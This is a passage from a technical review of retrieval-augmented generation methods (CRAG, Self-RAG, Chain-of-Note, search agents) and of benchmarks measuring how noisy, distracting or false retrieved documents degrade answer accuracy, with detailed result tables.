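CRAG fails most clearly on questions about religion. The evaluator most often graded these questions Correct, but the system answered only two of the 40 correctly. Yalavarthi attributes this to passages that were about the right person but did not state the person's religion. We would expect this from the training labels, which counted every passage from a person's article as relevant, whatever it was about. These passages are what Zhang and colleagues call inconsequential noise, which CRAG's evaluator is not built to detect. With only 40 questions, the exact percentage is uncertain, but the failure is too large to be chance.

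Some of the Correct action's apparent success on country and sport questions reflects how easy they are. When the evaluator rejected all the documents, Phi-3-mini still answered 73% of the country questions and 55% of the sport questions correctly from memory. *When Not to Trust Language Models* found that models can often guess such answers from the name in the question, without knowing the fact.

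Answers from memory were never right for questions about authors, composers and directors, so a replacement search would be most valuable there. These are also the questions whose subjects are works rather than people or places, and the evaluator most often graded them Ambiguous.

### Moving the evaluator to another subject

The evaluator graded 88.3% of ARC-Challenge questions Ambiguous, so it almost always led to the same action. These questions were of a new kind for the evaluator, since they are about science and rarely contain the name of a person or place for it to match. Phi-3-mini's high score of 85.2% on this dataset comes mostly from knowledge already in the model.

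Part of the 88.3% may be due to the thresholds. Yalavarthi kept the PopQA thresholds, which count a wider range of scores as Ambiguous than the 0.5 and −0.91 that Yan and colleagues had used for ARC-Challenge. For example, if the best document for a science question scored −0.95, it would be Ambiguous with Yalavarthi's settings and Incorrect with the original ones. An operator who uses the released evaluator on a new subject should therefore first check its scores on a sample of questions, and reset the thresholds if most of the scores fall between them.

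## Training or prompting the model to grade what it reads: Self-RAG and Chain-of-Note

CRAG relies on a separately trained evaluator, and Yan and colleagues leave removing it to future work. Asai and colleagues had already done without one in 2023 with Self-RAG, in which the generator does the grading itself. Chain-of-Note also has the generator judge what it reads, but in ordinary words.

### Self-RAG's four grades

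Self-RAG adds four kinds of new tokens, called reflection tokens, to the model's vocabulary. The model writes them between its sentences just as it writes words, so each one has a probability.

| Token | Question it answers | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | Does the next sentence need documents? | yes, no, continue with the current passage |
| Relevant | Does this passage help with the question? | relevant, irrelevant |
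| Supported | Does the sentence follow from the passage? | fully, partially, not at all |
| Useful | Is the whole answer helpful? | 1 to 5 |

The generator learned to write these tokens in three steps. First, Asai and colleagues had GPT-4 make roughly 47,000 judgements of the four kinds. They checked 20 of each kind by hand and agreed with GPT-4 on 95% of the Retrieve and Relevant judgements, 90% of the Supported ones and 80% of the Useful ones.

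Next, they trained a critic, a copy of Llama-2-7B, to imitate GPT-4. On held-out judgements, the critic matched GPT-4 93.8% of the time for Retrieve, 93.5% for Supported, 80.2% for Relevant and 73.5% for Useful. It therefore disagreed with GPT-4 about one time in five on Relevant, the token meant to catch irrelevant passages.

Finally, the critic inserted tokens into about 146,000 existing pairs of instructions and answers. Where it judged that a sentence needed documents, the system searched with both the instruction and the finished answer, and the critic graded the results. If any passage was relevant and supported the sentence, the system added it to the example. The generator, Llama-2 with 7 or 13 billion parameters, then learned to write the answers with the tokens included. The system does not use the critic after training.

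In these examples, the answer existed before the passage was retrieved. If the answer was right and a passage contradicted it, the critic would mark the sentence as unsupported. In use, the model reads the passage first and then writes a sentence based on it. The training also favoured passages that agreed with the answer, so the model probably got little practice in overruling misleading ones.

### One question from start to finish

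Take the question of who sings with Shaggy on "It Wasn't Me".

1. The model compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no" for the Retrieve token. It searches if "yes" has more than a set share of the two, which Asai and colleagues put at 0.2 for most tasks. Otherwise, it answers from memory.
2. Suppose that the search returns three passages. The model reads each one separately, marks it as relevant or irrelevant, and writes an answer based on it.
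3. The model grades how well each answer follows from its passage and how useful the answer is.
4. The system computes a score for each answer and returns the one with the highest.

The score of an answer y to question x, written from passage d, is

$$f = p(y \mid x, d) + 1.0\, s_{\text{rel}} + 1.0\, s_{\text{sup}} + 0.5\, s_{\text{use}}$$

The first term is the probability the model gave to the words of the answer. The relevance score is the probability of "relevant" divided by the combined probability of "relevant" and "irrelevant". The support score is the probability of "fully" plus half that of "partially", divided by the combined probability of the three support options. The usefulness score runs from −1 to 1. An operator can change the three weights without retraining the model, or make the system reject every unsupported sentence.

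The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Passage | Answer | Words | Relevant | Supported | Useful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credits Rikrok | Rikrok | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 3.00 |
| Credits Sean Paul | Sean Paul | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 3.05 |
| Rivers of Zimbabwe | Shaggy's band | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

The grades easily eliminate the passage about rivers. They cannot separate the other two, because both are on topic and each answer repeats what its passage states. Only the first term could, and it might be lower for Sean Paul if the model's memory of Rikrok were strong enough to outweigh the passage.

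Reading the passages separately also prevents the model from detecting disagreements between them. If two more passages credited Rikrok, each would produce an answer scoring about 3.00, and Self-RAG would still choose the single answer scoring 3.05. Self-RAG does account for agreement on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, where it adds up the scores for each option.

### What "supported" checks

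For the Supported token, Asai and colleagues told GPT-4 to check each statement only against the passage and not to use outside knowledge to judge whether it was true. The Useful token does not cover truth either, since it is defined by whether an answer is helpful and informative, regardless of whether it is factual.

The check can catch a model that misreads its source. In one example, Self-RAG wrote that Rory Tapner had been chief executive of the bank Coutts since 2010. According to the passage, he had stepped down in 2015, and the model marked its sentence as contradictory. A system could use that mark to drop the sentence or warn the reader.

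Self-RAG can fail when the retrieved passage is misleading. Asked who wrote *The Lie*, it retrieved a passage about *Lying*, an essay by Sam Harris, and answered "Sam Harris". It marked the passage as relevant and the answer as fully supported, and gave the answer the top grade for usefulness. Human annotators judged the relevance and support marks to be wrong. The passage was true but about a different book. A false passage about the right book would be even harder to catch, because an answer that repeated it would be wrong but correctly marked as fully supported.

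Self-RAG also relies less on memory than other models do. Asai and colleagues measured how often a model's correct answers were missing from the retrieved passages. The rate was 15% to 20% for three ordinary models, but only 2% for Self-RAG. Staying close to the passages makes answers easier to verify, but it also weakens the model's only means of noticing a false statement in them, which is its own memory.

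### The results of 2023

The table shows accuracy, except for Biography, where it shows FactScore. The third row is Llama-2-7B trained on the same answers as Self-RAG but without passages or reflection tokens.

| System | PopQA | TriviaQA | PubHealth | ARC-Challenge | Biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, from memory | 14.7 | 30.5 | 34.2 | 21.8 | 44.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, plain RAG | 38.2 | 42.5 | 30.0 | 48.0 | 78.0 |
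| Llama-2-7B with ordinary training, plain RAG | 48.7 | 57.3 | 64.3 | 65.8 | 78.2 |
| Self-RAG, 7B | 54.9 | 66.4 | 72.4 | 67.3 | 81.2 |
| ChatGPT, from memory | 29.3 | 74.3 | 70.1 | 75.3 | 71.8 |
| ChatGPT, plain RAG | 50.8 | 65.7 | 54.7 | 75.3 | not tested |

On PubHealth, Self-RAG scored 42.4 points higher than plain RAG using Llama-2 without fine-tuning, but ordinary fine-tuning accounts for 34.3 of those points. Self-RAG beat Llama-2 with ordinary fine-tuning by 1.5 to 9.1 points, depending on the dataset.

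Self-RAG's clearest advantage was in citing sources. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that need long answers, 66.9% of its citations supported the statement they accompanied, compared with 5.0% for the model with ordinary training. Its answers were no more correct, scoring 30.0 against the other model's 31.0.

Self-RAG's gain on PopQA looks smaller in Yan and colleagues' later figures. They measured plain RAG with Llama-2-7B at 50.5, compared with Asai and colleagues' 38.2, which cuts Self-RAG's lead from 16.7 points to 4.4. When they ran plain RAG on Self-RAG's own trained model, it scored 52.8, so the grading adds 2.1 points, or about 29 of the 1,399 questions. They took Self-RAG's score of 54.9 from the original paper, so the two systems may have used different prompts.

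### Self-RAG without its special training

Yan and colleagues also ran Self-RAG's procedure on Llama-2-7B without the training on reflection tokens.

| Method, untrained Llama-2-7B | PopQA | Biography | PubHealth | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 50.5 | 44.9 | 48.9 | 43.4 |
| Self-RAG | 29.0 | 32.2 | 0.7 | 23.9 |

Self-RAG did worse than plain RAG on all four datasets. The reported explanation is that an ordinary model has never learned to write the tokens the method depends on. The score of 0.7 on PubHealth suggests that the model hardly ever produced a usable answer.

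Most of the method is missing without the training, so this is not evidence that grading does harm. But an operator who switches to a newer generator has to train it on the reflection tokens first, and an operator who uses a model through an API usually cannot add tokens to its vocabulary.

Self-RAG is also slower. Excluding retrieval, it took 0.741 seconds per question on PopQA, about twice as long as plain RAG. Because it writes a separate answer for every passage, its computation per token can reach five times that of plain RAG.

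### Chain-of-Note: writing out the judgement

Chain-of-Note needs no new tokens. The generator receives all the documents in one prompt, writes a short note on each, and then answers. Yu and colleagues define three cases:

- The document answers the question, and the model bases its answer on it.
- The document does not answer the question but gives useful context, and the model combines that context with what it knows.
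- The documents are irrelevant and the model does not know the answer, so it replies "unknown".

The passage stating that England remained Catholic until 1534 belongs to the second case. A good note would record that the passage dates the break with Rome, not the return of Catholic churches, which might stop the model from answering 1534. Because all the notes are in one text, the model can also compare documents, which Self-RAG's generator cannot do. If one note credits Rikrok and the next credits Sean Paul, the model has access to the contradiction before it answers, but the method gives no rule for choosing between them.

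A strong model can follow the method from a prompt alone, as Yu and colleagues had GPT-4 do. They trained Llama-2-7B on notes that GPT-4 wrote for 10,000 questions from Natural Questions. The notes raised its average exact match over three question sets from 48.5 to 50.5. Their main claim is that notes help with noisy documents, and the gain was 7.9 points when no document contained the answer. These documents were ordinary search results, not chosen for containing false answers, so the result supports the claim much better for unhelpful documents than for misleading ones. They also report that the trained model declined to answer 10.5 percentage points more often on questions about events after its training.

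Part of the benefit of Chain-of-Note may come just from writing something before the answer. When told only to reason step by step, GPT-4 scored within 0.4 points of its Chain-of-Note results on Natural Questions and WebQuestions. Chain-of-Note had a clear lead only on TriviaQA, where it scored 3.4 points higher.

Llama-2-7B took 12.02 seconds per question when it wrote notes, about 20 times as long as the 0.61 seconds it took with plain RAG. Yu and colleagues therefore trained another version that wrote notes in half of its training and answered directly in the other half. After training, it answered directly in 0.61 seconds. It handled noise slightly less well than the version that wrote notes, but better than plain RAG.

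### Checking whether the evidence is sufficient

Later systems again separate judging from writing, but apply a better test than CRAG's evaluator does. SIM-RAG, one of the methods that Rathee, V and colleagues (2026) survey in *Test-time Corpus Feedback*, uses a separate critic model to judge whether the retrieved text is sufficient to answer the question. Such a critic should catch the passages that CRAG's evaluator let through on questions about religion.

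It would not catch the passage about Sean Paul, because a false passage can be sufficient by Joren and colleagues' definition. A critic that stops the search once the evidence is sufficient could stop at the false passage, as CRAG can.

### Models that search and judge as they reason

The survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026) treats Self-RAG as an early step towards models that control the whole search. These models, often called search agents, decide what to look for, read the results, and then search again or answer. They grade the results as part of their reasoning, without separate tokens or scores. One common training approach, used for the 7-billion-parameter model Search-R1, rewards the model when its final answer is correct.

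Lee and colleagues tested whether this control helps under noise. They compared reasoning models that had a retriever, a calculator and other tools with the same models without tools. The tools improved scores when the input was clean but lowered them under every kind of noise, from random documents to text that resembled the question. Lee and colleagues attribute the drop to two causes: an agent treats what its tools return as correct, and a wrong idea from one step shapes the next search. With distractors in the prompt, accuracy also fell as the models' reasoning grew longer.

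A false document at the top of the results does more damage. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) built small artificial internets of thousands of linked articles, each labelled for accuracy and credibility, and let models search them without limit. A single false source ranked first cut GPT-5's accuracy from 65.1% to 18.2%. The true articles were still available, but the agents rarely searched further when sources conflicted, and they remained confident in their wrong answers. *RAGCap-Bench* (2025) describes the same tendency in the logs of several systems, which often forced their reasoning to fit the search results.

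Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026) separated the possible causes in *DeepStress*. They replaced the search tool with a language model that writes one document for each query, and controlled whether the source looks trustworthy, whether the text is relevant, and whether its claims are true. An untrustworthy document, for example, carries the address of a known fake-news site. They varied one property at a time, making it hold for 0%, 50% or 100% of documents, and kept the other two at 100%. They tested 12 systems, including GPT-5-mini and Search-R1, on 400 questions. Three annotators checked 50 of the documents, and their labels matched the intended ones 96.4% of the time for trustworthiness and 85.5% for truth.

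Their scoring gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Declining to answer, or running out of searches, earns 1 − ρ, where ρ is the product of the shares of trustworthy, relevant and true documents. If all the documents are trustworthy and relevant but half are false, ρ is 0.5 and declining earns 0.5. If all are false, ρ is 0 and declining earns as much as a correct answer.

Several of the open-weight agents answered confidently from sources with obvious signs of unreliability. The systems also answered many HotpotQA questions correctly from memory when every document was false. That is useful, but a test on familiar facts can make an agent look better at judging documents than it is. Rousseau and colleagues therefore took half of their questions from BrowseComp-Plus, whose questions the models could not answer from memory.

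### Training on bad documents

Training a search agent on distracting documents can improve its answers. In *RAGShaper* (2026), an agent reached an average exact match of 48.8 when its training examples included such documents, compared with 33.8 when it was trained only on clean examples.

Lee and colleagues compared four remedies for a small model, Qwen3-4B. The table gives the model's scores on their three retrieval datasets when the prompt contained text resembling the question, and the averages are calculated from those scores.

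| Remedy | SealQA | MultihopRAG | Musique | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1 | 29.0 | 17.5 | 26.5 |
| Instructions in the prompt | 30.0 | 31.0 | 22.0 | 27.7 |
| Training on example answers | 13.1 | 26.0 | 16.2 | 18.4 |
| Reward for a correct answer | 31.8 | 28.0 | 22.4 | 27.4 |
| The same, plus a reward for finding the helpful text | 36.7 | 32.0 | 20.5 | 29.7 |

The last remedy rewards the model for identifying the useful information during its reasoning, which is close to what a good Chain-of-Note does. It had the best average score, but only 3.2 points above the score with no remedy. A related model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, averaged 66.2 on the same datasets without distractors, so most of the loss from distractors remained. Training on example answers made the model worse, which Lee and colleagues attribute to its forgetting earlier skills.

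*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) points out a further weakness of rewarding correct answers. A model that ignores a conflict between its sources and answers correctly by luck earns the same reward as one that resolved the conflict carefully. Rewarding accurate citations does not solve this, because a citation can support a statement that other sources contradict, and five pages that copy one error look like five confirmations. The paper proposes a benchmark that tests whether a model recognises independent sources, reports conflicts between them, and settles those conflicts by how authoritative and recent each source is. The benchmark's labels are also used to train reward models, which grade an agent's use of evidence during training.

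## Testing the methods with controlled amounts of noise

When developers test a method on real search results, they do not control how much of the retrieved text is noise, so their scores cannot show how noisy the documents must be before a trigger or a filter becomes useful. In Magic Mushroom, Zhang and colleagues set the noise ratio themselves and ran SKR, DRAGIN, CRAG and Chain-of-Note on the same questions. SKR, DRAGIN and CRAG did much worse than in their developers' own tests.

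### Building the documents

The benchmark has 7,468 questions about a single fact, taken from Natural Questions, and 3,925 multi-step questions from HotpotQA. The main results come from a public test set of 1,584 single-fact questions. Each question has its own pool of 41 documents:

- Ten supporting documents. GPT-4 wrote them by rephrasing one Wikipedia passage while keeping the answer.
- Ten distracting documents. GPT-4 replaced the answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person or year, and reworded the rest.
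- Seven low-quality documents. Some are Wikipedia passages on the topic in which GPT-4 changed the facts. Others contain little information or leftover web formatting.
- Seven inconsequential documents. These are neighbouring paragraphs from the same Wikipedia page, and GPT-4 checked that they were accurate and did not reveal the answer.
- Seven irrelevant documents, from Wikipedia pages that belong to other questions.

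Two people independently checked each supporting, distracting and low-quality document.

The generator always receives ten documents. For a noise ratio of 30%, the test draws seven supporting documents and three noise documents at random. Just under a third of the 31 noise documents in the pool are distracting, so at 50% noise the generator receives, on average, five supporting documents and one or two distracting ones. At 90%, it receives one supporting document and about three distracting ones.

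GPT-4 marks each reply 0, 1, 3 or 5. A partly correct reply earns some credit, so a score of 60 does not mean that 60% of the replies were right. Zhang and colleagues had people mark 200 replies at each noise ratio, and the average human marks were close to GPT-4's. All of these replies came from plain RAG with Llama-3.1-8B, so the check does not cover the other methods.

### From clean documents to pure noise

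The table gives the correctness scores of Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over three runs. The no-retrieval baseline is the same in every column because the model receives no documents.

| System | 0% noise | 50% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 84.1 | 73.9 | 44.9 | 18.0 |
| Chain-of-Note | 87.1 | 74.9 | 45.2 | 14.5 |
| CRAG | 70.9 | 65.4 | 37.3 | 21.7 |
| DRAGIN | 57.0 | 53.1 | 41.4 | 30.9 |
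| SKR | 41.5 | 39.1 | 38.4 | 36.7 |
| No-retrieval baseline | 36.8 | 36.8 | 36.8 | 36.8 |

Plain RAG lost 10 points as the noise ratio rose from 0% to 50%, and another 29 between 50% and 90%. Zhang and colleagues describe 50% as the threshold beyond which performance collapses, but the steepest drop, 27 points, came when noise replaced the last supporting document.

Plain RAG beat SKR, DRAGIN and CRAG at every noise ratio up to 90%. At 100% noise, all three beat plain RAG, but none beat the model answering from memory, so switching retrieval off would be the best choice if every document were known to be noise.

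The results were similar for the other generators. Zhang and colleagues tested up to ten, from a 1-billion-parameter Llama to DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Below 100% noise, the only trigger or filter to beat plain RAG was SKR with DeepSeek-R1 at 90% noise, which scored 60.4 against 57.9. At 100% noise, no method beat the same model answering from memory by more than one point.

### How often SKR and DRAGIN searched

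SKR's score hardly changes across the table. A simple explanation is that SKR and DRAGIN seldom searched, so document quality made little difference. Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that both methods have a mechanism for judging how useful documents are, which keeps out noise but also helpful text. However, neither method assesses documents.

The scores give a rough estimate of how often they did. Suppose that a system searches for a share s of the questions, that these are a random sample, and that it does as well as plain RAG on them and as well as memory on the rest. Then

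$$s = \frac{\text{method} - \text{memory}}{\text{plain RAG} - \text{memory}}$$

where each term is a score on clean documents. For SKR this is (41.5 − 36.8) / (84.1 − 36.8), or about 10%. For DRAGIN it is (57.0 − 36.8) / (84.1 − 36.8), or about 43%.

The assumption of a random sample is certainly not exact, because both triggers are meant to pick out questions that the model cannot answer. If they do, each search raises the score by more than average, and fewer searches would explain the same score. If SKR had searched only for questions that the model got wrong from memory, searching on about 6% of questions would be enough to explain its score. DRAGIN's figure is also less exact than SKR's, because DRAGIN can search several times, or too late to help. The figure is best read as an estimate that DRAGIN benefited from retrieval on about 43% of questions.

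We can also estimate the share of questions on which each method searched without using the memory score. Between 0% and 100% noise, plain RAG lost 66.1 points, SKR 4.8 and DRAGIN 26.1. If the loss is proportional to the number of questions searched, SKR searched on 7% of questions and DRAGIN on 39%, close to the first estimates.

Zhang and colleagues published memory scores on these questions for five other generators. For those models, the first formula puts SKR's share between 16% and 29%, so they were also far too confident that they needed no help.

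With ten supporting documents available, Qwen-2.5-7B abstained on 55.8% of questions under SKR but on only 13.8% under plain RAG. Most of SKR's abstentions must therefore have come on questions for which it did not search. On these, the model first responded that it needed no additional information, then abstained when answering from memory. A rule that started a search whenever the model abstained would have caught these cases.

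DRAGIN abstained even more often with this generator, on 66.8% of questions, close to the model's rate without any documents (65.6%). The prompt's wording may be responsible. The prompts for plain RAG and for answering from memory instruct the model to use one fixed sentence when it cannot answer. If DRAGIN's prompt did the same, the model was copying a set phrase, so its uncertainty about each word would have been low and DRAGIN would not have triggered a search.

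### Corrected answers and new errors

Zhang and colleagues also compared each system's answers with those the same model gave from memory. They measured how much the score rose on questions that the model had answered wrongly (the rectification rate), how much it fell through new wrong answers (the hallucination rate), and how much it fell because the model now abstained (the confusion rate). The figures fit together:

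$$\text{score} = \text{memory} + \text{corrected} - \text{new errors} - \text{new abstentions}$$

For plain RAG with Llama-3.1-8B on clean documents, this gives 36.8 + 49.9 − 2.4 − 0.2 = 84.1, its score in the main table. The next table shows, for the same model, the points corrected on clean documents and the points lost to new errors at four noise ratios.

| System | Corrected, 0% noise | New errors, 0% | New errors, 50% | New errors, 90% | New errors, 100% |
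|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 49.9 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 12.8 | 23.4 |
| Chain-of-Note | 52.0 | 1.1 | 4.4 | 13.5 | 27.2 |
| CRAG | 39.8 | 3.4 | 5.8 | 14.2 | 18.4 |
| DRAGIN | 23.4 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 6.4 | 9.4 |
| SKR | 9.7 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 4.6 | 5.1 |

CRAG is the only one of these methods that filters documents, but it introduced more errors than plain RAG at 0%, 50% and 90% noise. It introduced fewer only at 70% (8.3 against 9.6) and at 100%.

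Zhang and colleagues credit SKR with limiting new errors under noise. Its rate of new errors is almost constant, but it is also the highest of the five on clean documents, which is odd for a method that rarely searched and had only supporting documents to find. Most of these errors probably have nothing to do with retrieval. When a model answers the same question from memory twice, a right answer sometimes becomes wrong, or a wrong one right. At 100% noise, where no document contained the answer, SKR still gained 5.8 points from corrected answers and lost 5.1 to new errors. Changes of about five points in either direction may therefore be ordinary variation.

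The same figures show the most any trigger could have gained. An ideal trigger would use plain RAG's answer only where it improved on the model's answer from memory, so its score would be the memory baseline plus the gain from the answers plain RAG corrected.

| | 0% noise | 50% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 84.1 | 73.9 | 44.9 | 18.0 |
| Ideal trigger | 86.7 | 78.8 | 58.2 | 42.3 |
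| Possible gain | 2.6 | 4.9 | 13.3 | 24.3 |

On clean or moderately noisy documents, then, even a perfect trigger could add only a few points for this model, and an imperfect one easily loses more. A method like SKR also can't achieve the larger gains at 90% and 100% noise, because they depend on detecting that the documents are bad, and SKR decides whether to retrieve before it has any documents.

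### CRAG with good documents

When all ten documents contained the answer, CRAG scored 13.2 points below plain RAG with Llama-3.1-8B. Zhang and colleagues combined CRAG with eight generators, and the loss ranged from 8.5 to 14.0 points. The 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 lost 13.1 points. Since a stronger generator did not reduce the loss, the cause is probably what CRAG did to the documents before the generator read them.

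CRAG's evaluator may have rejected good documents, or its filter may have cut the sentence with the answer. Llama-3.1-8B abstained on 11.5% of questions under CRAG and 2.4% under plain RAG, which supports either explanation because a model might abstain when the text it receives lacks the answer. Yalavarthi's analysis suggests that the evaluator mainly matches names, and a question such as "Who was the goddess of spring growth in Greek mythology?" names no person, place or work to match.

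CRAG also performed worse on pure noise than the paper's text suggests. Zhang and colleagues write that every method except Chain-of-Note beat plain RAG by a significant margin at 100% noise, but their full results do not support this. The table shows the number of generators with which each method beat plain RAG, and its average lead.

| Method | Generators tested | Ahead of plain RAG | Average lead, in points |
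|---|---|---|---|
| SKR | 10 | 10 | 18.4 |
| DRAGIN | 5 | 4 | 5.3 |
| Chain-of-Note | 10 | 7 | 2.5 |
| CRAG | 8 | 3 | 0.8 |

The claim holds for SKR and mostly for DRAGIN. CRAG led by 2.6 to 5.0 points with Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and trailed by 0.1 to 2.1 points with the other five generators. Differences of that size on 1,584 questions are close to a tie. Chain-of-Note, which Zhang and colleagues single out as the exception, did better than CRAG. Its largest lead was with DeepSeek-R1, by 27.5 to 17.9.

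SKR's large average lead comes from models that already know many of the answers. With DeepSeek-R1, SKR scored 57.4 on pure noise because it mostly did not retrieve, and the model scored about 58 from memory alone.

### One kind of noise at a time

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B one kind of noise at a time. Distracting documents did the most harm. With each of the other three kinds, scores did not fall sharply until about 90% of the documents were noise. The 50% threshold in the main results therefore depends largely on the distracting documents in the mixture.

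The methods' curves crossed when about 90% of the documents were distracting, and beyond that point SKR and DRAGIN did better than the rest. This agrees with the main results, since false documents do the least harm to the methods that search least often.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the danger of distracting noise with SKR, which scored 40.56 with Llama and 23.02 with Qwen when only 10% of the documents were distracting. This is a poor example because SKR had scored only 41.5 and 25.5 on clean documents in the main test, so the noise lowered its scores by about 1 and 2.5 points. Its scores were low because it rarely searched.

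They also varied the position of the supporting documents in the prompt. Llama was insensitive to the order, whereas Qwen did worse when the supporting documents were in the middle. Under heavy noise, Qwen did better with them close to the question. Reordering documents can therefore help some generators, without discarding any documents. Zhang and colleagues warn that reordering could also make distracting and inconsequential documents more harmful.

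*Pandora's Box or Aladdin's Lamp* (2024), an earlier benchmark, used a wider range of noise than Magic Mushroom, including random strings of words and text with spelling errors. It created false answers using related names and relations from Google results. The main difference is that Magic Mushroom lets testers choose the proportion of each kind of noise.

### Four realistic mixtures

The main test always uses roughly the same mix of noise, but the mix in a real search depends on the subject and the search engine. Zhang and colleagues therefore made four mixtures to imitate typical situations. The upper half of the table gives the share of each kind of document, and the lower half gives the scores of Llama-3.1-8B.

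| | Web search | Unmoderated forum | Large uncurated collection | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 30% | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| Distracting | 30% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Inconsequential | 10% | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Low-quality | 10% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Irrelevant | 20% | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| Plain RAG | 46.8 | 75.2 | 69.9 | 47.5 |
| Chain-of-Note | 47.5 | 75.6 | 74.2 | 35.9 |
| CRAG | 54.8 | 65.1 | 57.2 | 46.5 |
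| DRAGIN | 38.9 | 53.7 | 52.3 | 48.0 |
| SKR | 39.1 | 40.1 | 38.6 | 38.7 |

With this generator, CRAG clearly beat plain RAG only on the web search mixture (54.8 against 46.8). With Qwen-2.5-7B, it beat plain RAG on both the web search mixture (40.3 against 36.6) and the misinformation mixture (42.6 against 33.6). On the other two mixtures, it lost to plain RAG by 9 to 13 points with both generators.

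CRAG did best relative to plain RAG on the two mixtures with the most distracting documents (30% and 40%). This is surprising because its filter cannot recognise a false statement, and Zhang and colleagues do not explain it. The reason may be that CRAG added text from a web search, or that its filter, which keeps at most five strips of text, happened to remove more of the false documents than the true ones.

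Plain RAG's scores are hard to explain. The web search mixture and the uncurated collection both have one distracting document for every supporting one, but the web search mixture has more supporting documents and less noise. Plain RAG should do at least as well on the web search mixture, but it scored 23 points lower there than on the uncurated collection. It even scored slightly lower than on the misinformation mixture, which has twice as many false documents as supporting ones. Something other than the proportions must have affected these scores, perhaps which documents the test drew. CRAG's win therefore shows that a filter can help on some mixtures, but not which ones.

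The best method also depended on the generator. On the misinformation mixture, Chain-of-Note was the worst method with Llama, scoring 35.9, but beat plain RAG by almost eight points with Qwen. Zhang and colleagues conclude that operators cannot easily predict the best combination of generator and method.

### How fair the comparison is

Zhang and colleagues state that they used the best settings from the original studies, but for SKR they used direct prompting, the weakest of the four versions in Wang and colleagues' own tests. They left out methods that need fine-tuning because these require access to training data. However, the nearest-neighbour version of SKR needs only labelled questions, which could have come from Magic Mushroom's development set of 4,810 single-fact questions. The results are therefore evidence against direct prompting, not SKR in general. A better version would probably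 have searched more often and come closer to plain RAG on clean documents, but it would have had little room to overtake plain RAG there, since even the ideal trigger did so only by a small margin.

DRAGIN's thresholds have a similar problem, because Su and colleagues published settings for Llama-2 and Vicuna but not for Llama-3.1, Qwen-2.5 or the distilled reasoning models. The test also removes the benefit of DRAGIN's search queries, which are its main advantage. The documents for each question come from a fixed pool in fixed proportions, so a better query apparently could not retrieve better documents.

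For CRAG, Zhang and colleagues used thresholds of 0.5 and −0.91, which its developers had chosen for health claims and multiple-choice science questions. The best thresholds for Natural Questions may be quite different. Zhang and colleagues also call CRAG's web search "optional" and do not specify whether they used it. If they switched it off, CRAG had nothing to replace the documents it rejected, and the test measured only its filter. If they left it on, the result at 100% noise is more damaging, because Wikipedia answers most of these questions and CRAG still scored 15 points below the model answering from memory.

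The documents are synthetic, and all the supporting documents for a question are rewordings of one passage. At 50% noise, the generator reads the right answer five times, while a real search might find one supporting passage and nine poor ones. This redundancy probably keeps plain RAG's score high at moderate noise and makes the defences look less useful than they would be with real search results. GPT-4 wrote the false documents to be fluent and plausible, so they are probably harder to recognise than much of the poor text on the web, although a good forgery would be just as hard to recognise.

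The full tables for the multi-step questions cover only plain RAG and Chain-of-Note, so the benchmark has no multi-step results for SKR, DRAGIN or CRAG. This gap matters most for DRAGIN, whose gains were largest on multi-step questions in its original tests and smallest on single-fact questions in the independent comparison of 35 methods.

Adding the missing methods would not be enough, because the multi-step noise seems to contain some of the answers. On these questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 25.1 from memory but 51.2 with plain RAG at 100% noise, and Llama-3.1-70B rose from 47.7 to 65.9. Documents with no useful information could hardly double a model's score. The likely cause is how GPT-4 made the distracting documents. It was told to replace the answer for the single-fact questions, but for the multi-step questions it was told only to change the passage's meaning by altering important words,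 which can leave the answer in place.

A large model can also answer many of the single-fact questions in Natural Questions from memory, because they are old and mostly about well-known subjects. DeepSeek-R1 scored about 58 without documents. On questions about a company's internal documents, a model without documents would score close to zero, and a trigger that often skipped the search would do far worse than SKR did here.

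### Newer models under noise

The models in Magic Mushroom date from 2024 and early 2025. Yang, Ma and Du (2026) tested newer ones in *RAGStress*, including Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. The study did not test any triggers or filters, but its results show how much damage remains for a defence to prevent.

The experiment started from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. For each question, the model Claude 3 Haiku wrote a short article containing the answer, and then 12 damaged versions of it, covering four kinds of damage at three levels of severity. The system retrieved five documents for each of 700 test questions. A search filter restricted these to one kind and level of damage, so only the documents changed between conditions. The table gives accuracy, averaged over the three levels of severity.

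| Documents | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 83.1 | 42.3 |
| Undamaged | 99.4 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 98.6 |
| Correct answer replaced by a wrong one | 52.2 | 74.7 | 50.4 | 29.9 | 27.2 |
| Text asserting a wrong answer | 51.0 | 89.2 | 65.0 | 42.1 | 31.7 |
| Related filler text | 98.2 | 99.3 | 98.9 | 99.0 | 94.0 |
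| All versions mixed | 82.4 | 95.0 | 91.3 | 81.6 | 74.7 |

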